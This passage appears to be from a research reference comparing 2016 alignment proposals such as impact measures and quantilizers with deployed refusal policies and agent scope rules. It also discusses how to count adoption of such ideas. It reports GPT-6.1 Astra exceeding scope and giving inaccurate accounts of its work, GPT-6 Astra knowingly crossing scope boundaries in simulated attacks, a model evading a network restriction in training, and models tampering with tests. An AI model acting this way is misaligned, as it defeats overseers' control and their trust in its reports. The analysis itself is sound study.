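**A large effect that the user wants.** Suppose the company has a legal duty to erase the old orders and tells the agent to do so. Archiving now earns no reward. Deleting still earns 10 and causes a change of 8, so the agent complies as long as $\lambda$ is below 1.25. Next the company asks the agent to move everything to an entirely new system, which earns 10 and causes a change of 80. The agent will do this only if $\lambda$ is below 0.125. But with a weight that low, it would also delete the table in the original task, where it was only supposed to tidy up, so no single weight gives the right behavior in both tasks.

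The designers could assign a higher reward to the larger job, but then someone has to decide how much impact is acceptable for each task. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting whatever follows causally from achieving the goal, such as the operator living in the new house. They also want the agent to ask about effects it isn't sure of, because the house's later collapse would also be a consequence of building it. A refusal policy avoids this problem because it doesn't measure the size of effects. It permits the move to a new system because it contains no rule against it.

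**Harm in small steps.** Suppose the agent deletes the table in 1,000 batches, each of which changes the average attainable value by 0.008. Apart from any discounting of later steps, the penalties add up to the same total as for one large deletion. If the agent instead deletes ten copies of a file, the first nine deletions barely affect what it can still do and the last affects it a lot, so AUP would put nearly the whole penalty on the last one. A filter that checks one command at a time would treat all ten deletions the same.

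Impact measures can also fail in long tasks, because the stepwise baseline assumes that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Worse, Wainwright and Eckersley point out that the agent might treat letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive option.

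### Whether the resemblance amounts to a match

Refusals are arguably a form of impact limitation, because refusal policies and impact measures both give up some usefulness to avoid harm, and both treat inaction as the safe default. They also fail in similar ways. A refusal policy that is too strict turns away harmless questions, and an attainable utility preservation (AUP) agent does nothing if its impact penalty is weighted too heavily.

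The first part is true but doesn't distinguish these methods from other safeguards. Passwords and speed limits also sacrifice some convenience to prevent harm.

Unlike impact measures, refusal policies mostly don't treat inaction as the default. Under an impact measure, doing nothing has a penalty of zero, and any action that changes much needs enough reward to justify it. Under a refusal policy, the model helps with a request unless it falls into a forbidden category, and only then does the model do little or nothing. Microsoft AI's training penalizes a model for declining a borderline request, so the model's default for most requests is to act.

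The two methods also combine safety with usefulness differently. A large enough reward can outweigh an impact penalty, so the agent may break eggs to make an omelette. Microsoft AI's gate gives a policy-breaking answer the minimum reward, however good the answer is in other respects. Krakovna and colleagues considered strict constraints of this kind and rejected them as a general way to avoid side effects, because a ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it.

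A further objection comes from the 2016 agenda, in which Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that designers can write an ad hoc penalty for a particular harm, such as tearing down nearby houses for materials, but say they want a general limit. A list of forbidden categories looks much more like the ad hoc approach, and is close to the growing list of exceptions that Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to replace.

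I think the best argument for the match is that a model that has learned to refuse thousands of different harmful requests may have learned a general idea of harm, and may apply it to cases that no policy mentions. Krakovna and colleagues discussed a similar possibility in 2018, that agents could be taught to avoid side effects through human feedback. They thought success would depend on how varied the feedback was and how well the agent generalized, and they expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable. Language models now generalize far better than the agents they had in mind, so their expectation may be out of date.

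Even so, a general idea of harmful requests would not suit this purpose, because refusals mostly address misuse, in which a person wants to use the model for something bad. Impact measures address side effects, in which the person wants something harmless but the agent's plan does damage. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes low-impact research as concerned with the "do nothing else" part of what an agent should do. A refusal, by contrast, settles whether the model should do the task at all.

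Of all refusals, partial ones most resemble impact measures, because the model completes some of the task and leaves out the rest. But under these policies, what the model leaves out depends on the kind of help involved, not on how much that help would change. If no part of a plan is forbidden, the model has no reason under the policies to scale it back.

### The four questions for refusals

Nothing in Microsoft AI's account of its refusal training suggests that the method came from impact measures. Microsoft AI credits the gate to 2017 work on reinforcement learning under constraints, a separate line of research that Turner and colleagues discuss as an alternative to their own. They object that listing every constraint is about as hard as writing a correct reward. Microsoft AI's account covers only one developer, so the origin of refusals elsewhere remains unknown.

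Refusal training evaluates a request and an answer against written policies, while an impact measure compares the results of acting with those of not acting. Refusal training also has no baseline state, no measure of deviation and no penalty that grows with the size of an effect.

Impact measures never had a strong guarantee that refusal training could have adopted. Turner and colleagues show that if an agent can still return to its starting state, it can have destroyed only a limited amount of value for the true, unknown goal, but they add that returning is often impossible. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents and tests it on benchmarks, lists the lack of any formal guarantee on harm among the original method's limits. Refusal training doesn't provide even Turner and colleagues' limited result,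 because it places no condition on the state in which an agent leaves the world.

Refusal policies and impact measures share only the broad aim of preventing harm. Developers keep refusals even though they make models less useful, a tradeoff they did not accept for the KL penalty in reasoning models. But they accept it for refusals in order to protect against misuse.

Refusal policies therefore fail the mechanism question and belong in none of the five categories, not even convergence. An adoption record shouldn't count them as impact measures. The rules developers give their agents about side effects and confirmation are a better candidate, because they at least concern the agent's own actions.

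## Side-effect rules and authorized scope in AI agents

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, distinguishes three ways an assistant can cause harm. The assistant can obey a harmful instruction, which refusals are meant to prevent. It can misunderstand a harmless one, as when a user asks it to clean up a desktop and it deletes all the files. Or it can understand the task but make a mistake while carrying it out. OpenAI has separate rules for misunderstandings and mistakes.

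### What the rules require

OpenAI introduced two principles for agents on September 12, 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec gives both in full. OpenAI's summary of the spec's August 2026 update mentions no change to either.

Under the principle of authorized scope, the agent and the user must share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent has to stop and ask. A product setting can establish this scope, for example when a user turns on automatic changes in a coding tool. For larger tasks, the agent can propose a scope. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. The assistant first asks the user to confirm a plan with a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit.

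OpenAI wants agents to record scopes in a partly structured form, with fields for the allowed tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. Every scope must include a time limit, after which the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope. Hacking, acquiring resources and starting sub-agents always need explicit authorization. The agent may not leave its scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest.

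The other principle is that, within the authorized scope, the agent should minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and keep each action in proportion to the task. OpenAI's list of side effects includes sent emails, deleted files, expanded permissions, and even the user's time and money spent on generating text. The agent should prefer steps it can undo itself to steps the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run.

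Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgment. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, for example in agentic tasks, even if asked. Claude should weigh lesser harms against the benefits, considering how likely, reversible and widespread the harms are. But Anthropic also considers it a fault for Claude to check in more than a simple task requires, and warns that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

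### Comparison with the 2016 wording

Besides a general penalty on side effects, Taylor and colleagues wanted an AI system "to notify us of any large impacts" that might result from achieving its goal.

| 2016 aim | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid large unintended side effects | Minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones | Avoid severe or irreversible harm, and weigh lesser harms |
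| Tell people about large impacts and ask about doubtful ones | Explain risky steps and get approval first | Check in when necessary, but not needlessly |
| Leave intended effects alone | Agree on acceptable side effects in the scope | Weigh harms against benefits |
| Penalize impact with a general formula | Considerations to balance, with no formula | Factors to weigh, with no formula |

OpenAI's wording on side effects is stricter than the original 2016 wording by Taylor and colleagues, because it isn't limited to large ones. Its notification rule is somewhat narrower. The 2016 wording covers any large impact, including a welcome one or one that results from completing the task as requested, while OpenAI's rule against bad surprises covers only negative outcomes that the user might not have intended. OpenAI's rule would probably still require a warning if, for example, an agent moved a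 company's orders to a new system exactly as requested and the accounting software could no longer read them.

The biggest difference is that the Model Spec has no formula for penalizing impact. In the earlier database example, an impact penalty led the agent to archive an old table instead of deleting it. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover them later.

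OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls this guidance a decision rubric, whose considerations the model should balance against completing the task quickly and effectively. This has the same basic form as a task reward minus a weighted penalty, except that nobody has specified the weight or the units.

If an agent remains unsure what the user prefers, OpenAI wants it to act in a way that would be acceptable across plausible scenarios. This is close to the reasoning behind attainable utility preservation (AUP), which is that the designers may have specified the wrong goal. The model has to generate those scenarios itself, whereas AUP's auxiliary goals can be random.

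### Permissions and prompts

A scope lists what an agent may do and requires it to ask about everything else, whereas a refusal policy lists what a model may not do. A scope can therefore rule out a destructive shortcut that nobody foresaw, as an impact measure was meant to do.

Scopes also remove the need to find one penalty weight that suits every task, because the user can authorize deletion for a move to a new system but not for tidying up.

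Still, permission and impact are different things. An agent that reads a colleague's private messages without permission has exceeded its scope, but it changes almost nothing, so an impact measure would barely register it. If an agent tidying a database has permission to delete tables, deleting the wrong one is within its scope, however much damage that does. Preventing that mistake falls to the side-effect rule, which depends on the model's judgment.

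Software can enforce some parts of a scope regardless of what the model decides. If a booking platform rejects any payment that would bring the total above $4,000, the agent can't overspend. That guarantee is narrow, because a spending limit wouldn't stop the agent from emailing the wrong client. OpenAI compares its approach to "least privilege", the security principle of giving each program only the access it needs. The Model Spec describes intended behavior, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's products keep or enforce such records.

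Permission prompts, which make an agent wait for the user's approval, work only if people read them. OpenAI warns that users who must confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything. Suppose a task has 100 steps, two of which are harmful. If the agent asks before every step and the user reads 5% of the prompts carefully, the user will catch 0.1 harmful steps on average. If it asks only before the six riskiest steps, including both harmful ones, and the user reads 80% of the prompts carefully, the average rises to 1.6. This second approach requires the agent to identify which steps are risky.

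### From the document to the model

OpenAI trains its models toward the Model Spec and tests them against it. It usually writes the document up to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior, so some of the gap between the two is deliberate. OpenAI also gives other reasons for the gap. Training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the rules, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also do the right thing in training for an unintended reason, then act differently in a new setting.

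To measure the gap, OpenAI published Model Spec Evals, a small set of scenarios chosen to cover as many of the document's rules as possible. OpenAI reports broad improvement over successive models, and notes that a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. Such a test can show whether a model has learned a rule, but it is poor at detecting rare failures. If a model breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, ten scenarios will reveal no failure about 82% of the time.

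Anthropic also acknowledges that training has limits and that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution. It promises to report discrepancies, for example in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. When it announced the constitution, Anthropic argued that explaining its reasons thoroughly makes training more likely to produce good values.

Training an agent to respect its scope is difficult partly because users also want an agent that doesn't give up. Suppose that finishing a task earns 1 point in training, and a grader deducts $P$ points when it flags the agent for leaving its scope.

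| Behavior | Finishes the task | Flagged by the grader | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up early | 50% | 0% | $0.50$ |
| Persists within scope | 60% | 5%, wrongly | $0.60 - 0.05P$ |
| Leaves the scope | 95% | 20% | $0.95 - 0.20P$ |

If $P$ is below 2.25, leaving the scope scores highest. If it is above 2.25, giving up does. No penalty makes the agent persist within its scope, as the developer wants. If the grader caught 30% of departures instead of 20%, any penalty between 1.4 and 2 would work. The developer needs better detection, because a larger penalty would only make the agent give up.

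### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI ran into a conflict of this kind in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October, but decided against it after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

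The same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorization, or on how it reported its work to users.

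The inaccurate reports undermine the other half of the 2016 wording, which concerns notification. That rule depends on the agent's honesty, because people can't approve, question or reverse an action that the agent has misdescribed.

None of these press accounts gives a failure rate for GPT-6.1 Astra, so how far the model fell short is unclear. The decision is still good evidence that OpenAI takes the rules seriously, because it gave up a planned launch at least partly over them. Developers of reasoning models gave up nothing comparable for the KL penalty.

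### Simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. The institute placed models in simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they completed an unauthorized attack. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but it faced a smaller set of tests. The models attacked no real systems, and the institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

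The institute's figures count completed attacks, so the rise could reflect greater skill, greater willingness to exceed limits, or both. If both newer models had attempted an attack in 40% of runs, success rates of 73% and 16% would produce almost exactly the reported results. The distinction matters to a developer deciding what to fix, though hardly to the victim of an attack. A model that had always been willing to leave its scope but lacked the skill would have looked safe in earlier tests.

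The runs provide better evidence about willingness. In some of them, GPT-6 Astra continued after the instructions had said that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorized environment. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, arguing that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, even though the scope list set out what was permitted.

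The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. If so, the 29.2% figure may not carry over to real systems. That suspicion would not excuse the behavior under OpenAI's own rules, which require a model to act as if side effects are real, even if it is probably in a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

In a real incident on September 20, a different OpenAI model got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An impact measure would probably have missed this clear breach of scope, because asking a chatbot a question changes very little.

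### Whether it is enough to ask

By October 2024, the researcher who devised AUP had come to doubt some of the field's original examples. He found it hard to imagine that a robot run by a language model would know that someone wanted a clean room, yet interpret the request so literally that it broke vases to finish sooner. He thought such a robot would more likely break them by accident, because it predicted the effects of its movements badly. If he is right, asking an agent to check in before drastic steps may be enough.

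Given a written rule about side effects, a language model can tell the intended effects of building a house from the side effects, which the penalty in the 2016 agenda couldn't do. A written rule also needs no auxiliary goals or value estimates.

Judgment learned from examples may fail in unfamiliar situations, a common objection that OpenAI's own account of imperfect generalization supports. A formula for penalizing impact would not necessarily avoid this problem, because developers would normally use the penalty in training, and the resulting policy would also be learned from examples. The formula would apply everywhere only if software calculated the penalty before each action. That calculation depends on predicting consequences, so a robot that misjudges the distance to a vase would miscalculate the penalty for moving its arm. Overman and Bayati's version of AUP for language-model agents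 is still only a research method.

Neither side of this argument expected what the institute observed. In those runs, GPT-6 Astra read its instructions correctly, identified the boundary and crossed it, so neither a better understanding of what people want nor another instruction to stay in scope would have helped. An impact penalty might have stopped the action if it was calculated outside the model and the effects were large enough. Software that withheld access would have stopped it regardless. Asking an agent to check in is probably a good remedy for misunderstandings, but it can't replace limits the agent can't override.

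### How closely the rules match impact measures

The origin of the rules is unknown. OpenAI compares them to a consultant's contract and to principles of software security, and doesn't mention impact research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which Taylor and colleagues cite for several ways to define and penalize impact. The rules in Anthropic's constitution could still come from ordinary caution about irreversible actions, which is older than impact measures, and no document traces their wording to his paper.

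Like the 2016 proposal, the rules have the system tell people about its effects and ask about doubtful ones, but they lack the proposal's general formula. They guarantee nothing beyond whatever limits software enforces. Their purpose is still to prevent harm that the user never asked for, and OpenAI has accepted drawbacks to keep to it.

The rules therefore count as convergence on one component of the proposal, and would count as adoption of that component if evidence showed that they were derived from it. This partial match can be dated to September 2025, when OpenAI published its principles for agents. Under a stricter standard, it would not count until a released model reliably follows them.

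## How the counting rule changes the adoption rate and the measured lag

An adoption record reduces many separate verdicts to two figures: the share of ideas that developers adopted, and how long adoption took. Both depend on what counts as adoption, and each of these three rules is harder to satisfy than the one before it:

1. Similar end: some deployed practice serves roughly the purpose of the old idea.
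2. Same mechanism: the practice also works in the same way.
3. Guarantee: the conditions that made the idea safe also hold in the deployed version.

The counting rules can give very different results for inductive ambiguity identification, the first topic of the 2016 agenda. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, describes a classifier trained only on house cats and dogs, so its training data doesn't determine whether a wild cat is a cat. A "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner handles this by keeping every hypothesis that fits the data so far. It labels a new picture only if all of those hypotheses agree on the label, and otherwise refers the picture to a person.

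In the simplest version, each hypothesis predicts yes or no, people never mislabel a picture, and one of the $N$ hypotheses is correct. The learner then makes no mistakes, because it answers only when the correct hypothesis agrees. It also asks at most $N-1$ questions, because every answer it receives eliminates at least one wrong hypothesis.

Chatbots and agents also ask for clarification, so the topic passes the first rule. It fails the second because they learn when to ask from examples and written rules and don't compare hypotheses. It also fails the third. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes of hypotheses and that the guarantee requires one hypothesis in the class to be correct, and nobody can show that a large neural network meets either condition.

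### Eight topics under three rules

The classification below is this reference's own, and reasonable readers could classify several entries differently. A topic counts if a matching practice ever entered a frontier pipeline, even if developers later dropped it. "Undetermined" means the public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

| Topic | Evidence | Similar end | Same mechanism | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
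| Inductive ambiguity identification | Written rules tell agents when to check in with users | Yes | No | No |
| Robust human imitation | Developers fine-tune models on example conversations, then apply reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Informed oversight | Developers monitor models' written reasoning, but GPT-6.1 Astra misreported some of its work | Yes | Undetermined | No |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Unit tests reward code that runs, but models can tamper with the tests | Yes | No | No |
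| Conservative concepts | Safety filters block some doubtful requests, but little is public about how they treat atypical ones | Undetermined | Undetermined | No |
| Impact measures | OpenAI and Anthropic tell agents to limit side effects, without a formula | Yes | No | No |
| Mild optimization | InstructGPT's training used a KL penalty, which can act like early stopping | Yes | Yes, in a weak form | No |
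| Averting instrumental incentives | Written rules restrict acquiring resources and undermining oversight | Yes | No | No |

| Rule | Adopted | Rate | Rate if every "undetermined" became "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar end | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Same mechanism | 2 of 8 | 25% | 50% |
| Guarantee | 0 of 8 | 0% | 0% |

For human imitation, Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that sees many earlier questions with one person's answers and learns to answer a new question as that person would. Supervised fine-tuning on human-written replies is nearly the same, although it usually mixes the work of many people. But Taylor and colleagues also remarked that much of supervised learning already imitated people, so the practice is older than their agenda. They wanted a guarantee that the imitation would eventually be robust, and developers don't have one.

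For informed oversight, the agenda describes Paul Christiano's suggestion that the system produce an action together with a report on it. Training would reward an informative report even when the report lowered the action's score. For example, a system that wrote a story would list the works it had borrowed from. Monitoring a model's reasoning has a similar purpose, but the public record doesn't show whether leading developers reward the reasoning for informing an overseer.

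The verdict on environmental goals is firmer because Taylor and colleagues considered the alternative of building ever more elaborate sensors that would be harder to fool, and judged it unlikely to scale to highly capable systems. A unit test is a sensor in this sense, so Microsoft AI's practice of resetting test files before grading improves the sensor without giving the model a goal about the world.

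The agenda's aim for instrumental incentives was to find objective functions under which a system gains nothing by deceiving its operators or gathering resources. A written rule against such behavior does not remove the gain. Training on single replies arguably does change the objective, because it removes the reward for influence over later turns. Accepting this argument for chatbots would raise the mechanism rate to 37.5%.

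Developers are not solely responsible for the zero in the last row. Taylor and colleagues admitted that they didn't yet know what a reasonable conservative concept was, or what guarantee would justify confidence in human oversight, so developers have no stated theorem whose conditions they could satisfy. Quantilizers have a theorem, but it requires a safe base distribution that the proposal didn't provide.

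### What published tallies count

Existing tallies mostly start from companies or current techniques rather than from a list of older proposals. Their counting rules differ as much as the three above.

The loosest rule counts research as well as use. *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, covers strategies "being employed or researched" by the forum's members, so a technique counts even if only one member has experimented with it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) selects techniques for being highly influential, which also doesn't require deployment. *Current AI safety techniques*, a forum post written when GPT-4 was new, separates use from research more carefully. It records that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning from human feedback and that Anthropic uses Constitutional AI, but it lists debate and automated red-teaming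 (using models to attack models) as research topics that Anthropic may or may not have put into practice.

Other tallies rely on documents. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to analyze the public documentation of six model families, and counted an objective only if the developer clearly stated an intention to train for it. All the developers defined alignment around helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but in recent documents they disclosed less about how they collect human feedback. Under such a rule, a practice can seem to disappear when a company stops describing it. Chalkidis also complains that writers often call a narrow service objective a universal "human value". The same loose wording makes a reward model for chatbot replies sound like a value learner.

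Scorecards can give credit for an activity whether or not it works. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) requires only public evidence that the activity exists. It gives OpenAI credit for advancing safety research because the company developed its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks. OpenAI gets no credit for reporting appropriate uses of its models, because its usage policies list only prohibited ones.

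The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, relying largely on public policies, research and disclosures, along with a survey that five companies completed. The index gives credit for work on monitoring models' reasoning. Anthropic came first with a C+, but the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

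Adoption of frontier safety frameworks, which describe how companies will test and control their most capable models, looks widespread if we count documents but falls to zero if we require proof, as it does for the eight early alignment ideas. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the contents of such documents, gave no company more than 40% for its safeguards against misuse, and found none that offered proof that the safeguards would be sufficient.

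### Measuring lag when some ideas remain unadopted

The lag is the time between an idea's proposal and its first use in a frontier pipeline. If developers still haven't adopted an idea after ten years, its lag is unknown but longer than ten years. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

Suppose a record contains five ideas. Developers adopted three of them, after 3, 5 and 6 years, and haven't adopted the other two after 10 years. The adoption rate is 60%. The median of the three known lags is 5 years, which is too short because it leaves out the two slowest ideas.

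The Kaplan–Meier method keeps them in. At each time $t_i$ when adoption occurs, it compares the number of ideas adopted, $d_i$, with the number still unadopted and under observation just before, $n_i$. The estimated share of ideas still unadopted after time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

| Years since proposal | Unadopted just before | Adopted | Share still unadopted |
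|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

The median lag is the first time at which this share falls to 50% or less, which here is 6 years.

Now suppose we count the other two ideas as adopted under different names, both after 3 years. Three of the five adoptions now occur at 3 years, so the unadopted share drops to 40% at that point. The adoption rate rises to 100% and the median lag falls to 3 years. Alignment research now appears to reach products twice as fast, even though no developer has changed anything.

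Every idea in this example is the same age, so careful counting would give the same answer as the formula. The formula becomes useful when ages differ. If we add a sixth idea, proposed two years ago and not yet adopted, the adoption rate falls from 60% to 50%, which could wrongly suggest that research had become less useful. The median lag stays at 6 years because the new idea leaves the calculation before the first adoption at 3 years. A record with many recent proposals should therefore include the curve as well as the rate.

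The method assumes that ideas observed only briefly will follow the same pattern as older ones. This is doubtful when researchers have abandoned the newer ideas, or when a similar practice already meets developers' needs and gives them less reason to adopt the original.

The rules give very different lags for the eight topics, all from 2016. Under the similar-end rule, practices that match human imitation and mild optimization were in a commercial model by 2022. Counterparts to environmental goals and impact measures followed by 2025, so half the topics had a match within about nine years. Under the mechanism rule, only a quarter of the topics have a match after ten years, so there is no median lag yet. Under the guarantee rule, no topic has a match.

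### Four dates for the quantilizer

Even if a generous counting rule treats quantilizers as adopted, the adoption date depends on which work counts. The agenda discussed quantilizers in 2016, so the lag is 3 years if adoption means OpenAI's experiments with a KL penalty in 2019, and 6 years if it means InstructGPT in 2022. The later date fits the definition of a frontier pipeline better, because the 2019 work was a research project.

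The history of the penalty makes both figures doubtful. Jaques and colleagues used it on neural networks in 2016, which would make the lag zero, and Todorov's work on KL control dates from 2007, which would make it minus nine years. A negative lag cannot measure how long an idea took to spread. It arises because the calculation starts with one idea and ends with a practice that, as far as anyone has shown, came from another. If the penalty arose independently, there is no lag to measure, and the quantilizer remains unadopted after ten years.

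Suppose the quantilizer is one of the two unadopted ideas in the hypothetical record of five:

| Treatment of the quantilizer | Adoption rate | Median lag |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2019, after 3 years | 80% | 5 years |
| Adopted in 2022, after 6 years | 80% | 6 years |
| Unadopted after 10 years | 60% | 6 years |
| Deleted from the record | 75% | 5 years |

Deleting the quantilizer's entry makes adoption seem more common and faster than keeping it listed as unadopted would, because it removes from the data a decade in which no developer is known to have taken up the idea.

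### The case for lenient counting

Researchers often carry ideas from one project to another, and citations don't record much of this. In the acknowledgments of the 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues thank Christiano, and to a lesser extent Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, for seeding many of the research directions. They say Christiano strongly influenced the sections on informed oversight and human imitation. Christiano and Amodei later co-wrote OpenAI's early papers on learning from human preferences. A rule that looks only for a matching algorithm would miss this connection.

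The acknowledgments also show that some of the influence ran from people who later built AI systems to the theorists. Crediting MIRI's agenda with everything Christiano later did at OpenAI would get the order of events wrong. With lenient counting, researchers can credit a community for shared ideas, but they can't easily tell which member's work mattered.

A framing can be influential even when the proposed solution isn't. The agenda was about how to keep a system from pushing a flawed goal too far, and researchers familiar with that problem might recognize overoptimization sooner. This is plausible but hard to test, because we can't observe how research in the 2010s would have gone without the agenda.

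Independent convergence on an idea can also count in its favor. If engineers who never read about quantilizers found that they had to keep a model near a trusted starting point, the theorists had identified a real problem. Lambert (2024) traces reinforcement learning from human feedback to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control, so a useful method can come from several fields. The engineers' success shows that limiting drift is useful, but it doesn't show that limiting drift prevents rare disasters.

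*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gives another reason to value imperfect versions. Putting ideas into practice builds expertise, which informs later research and makes future methods easier to implement. More ambitious proposals such as debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge, need some of the same technical components. On this view, a diluted version of an idea may be a step toward a faithful one, and a record that gives it no credit would undervalue the work.

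### The case for strict counting

The strongest reason for a strict rule is that a safety idea's name can remain in use without the protection it originally described. A reader who learns that seven of eight safety ideas are in use may conclude that frontier models are mostly safe by the standards of 2016, but under the guarantee rule, none of the seven provides the protection the agenda called for.

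There is also reason to expect partial adoption to leave out the valuable part of an idea. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to implement a safety technique when its "safety tax" is low, meaning it adds little complexity and doesn't make the model less capable. The paper recommends its own method, which adds synthetic text to the pretraining data, partly on these grounds. This is sensible advice to inventors, but it means that developers tend to adopt the components with the lowest safety tax. In reward modelling, they kept the learned score but not the distribution over human values, which was harder to implement. Under a lenient counting rule, an idea would count as adopted even if it had lost the part that made it safe.

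Being strict about origin also guards against crediting research that had no effect. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a former OpenAI researcher, describes how hard that effect is to judge even when alignment researchers did the work themselves. The essay argues that OpenAI's papers on human feedback differ little from what someone trying only to make models more capable would have done. WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The researcher recalls that colleagues justified it as an alignment project because looking things up might make models more honest.

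Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. The essay replies that raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. That preference is good evidence that human feedback mattered, but it doesn't settle whether another company would soon have found the method anyway.

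### When strict counting misleads

Few engineering ideas would pass the guarantee rule. Proximal policy optimization loosened the hard limit in trust region policy optimization, and GRPO changed the method again. Engineers still regard all three methods as one family and would find it odd to say that the trust-region idea failed. Holding alignment ideas to a stricter standard needs a justification.

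One explanation is that the guarantee was the quantilizer's main purpose. A trust region mainly keeps training stable, which engineers can check directly. A quantilizer is supposed to limit harms too rare to appear in tests, so nobody can confirm from ordinary results that a loose copy still works. This justifies the guarantee rule for safety claims, but a recognizable descendant should be enough to show influence.

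Under a strict rule, a vague proposal can also be easier to count as adopted than a precise one. Quantilizers fail the mechanism rule because Taylor defined them exactly, which makes it clear that a KL penalty does something else. Mild optimization passes in a weak form, partly because the agenda described it in ordinary words and called early stopping an ad hoc example.

### Who gains from each rule

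Lenient counting benefits theorists and their funders, because work that seemed to go nowhere then counts as being in daily use. Developers gain most, since they can present ordinary training methods as the fulfilment of a safety programme. Fowler makes a related complaint in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*. He thinks a grant to OpenAI allowed the company to "safety-wash" its product, though he is unsure how much this mattered.

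Strict counting lets critics of the companies say that developers ignored a decade of warnings, and it lets critics of theory say that the decade produced nothing usable. It also helps researchers who want money for an old topic, because a topic that looks unadopted is easier to present as neglected. A theorist might therefore prefer the lenient rule when claiming credit for past work and the strict rule when applying for a grant.
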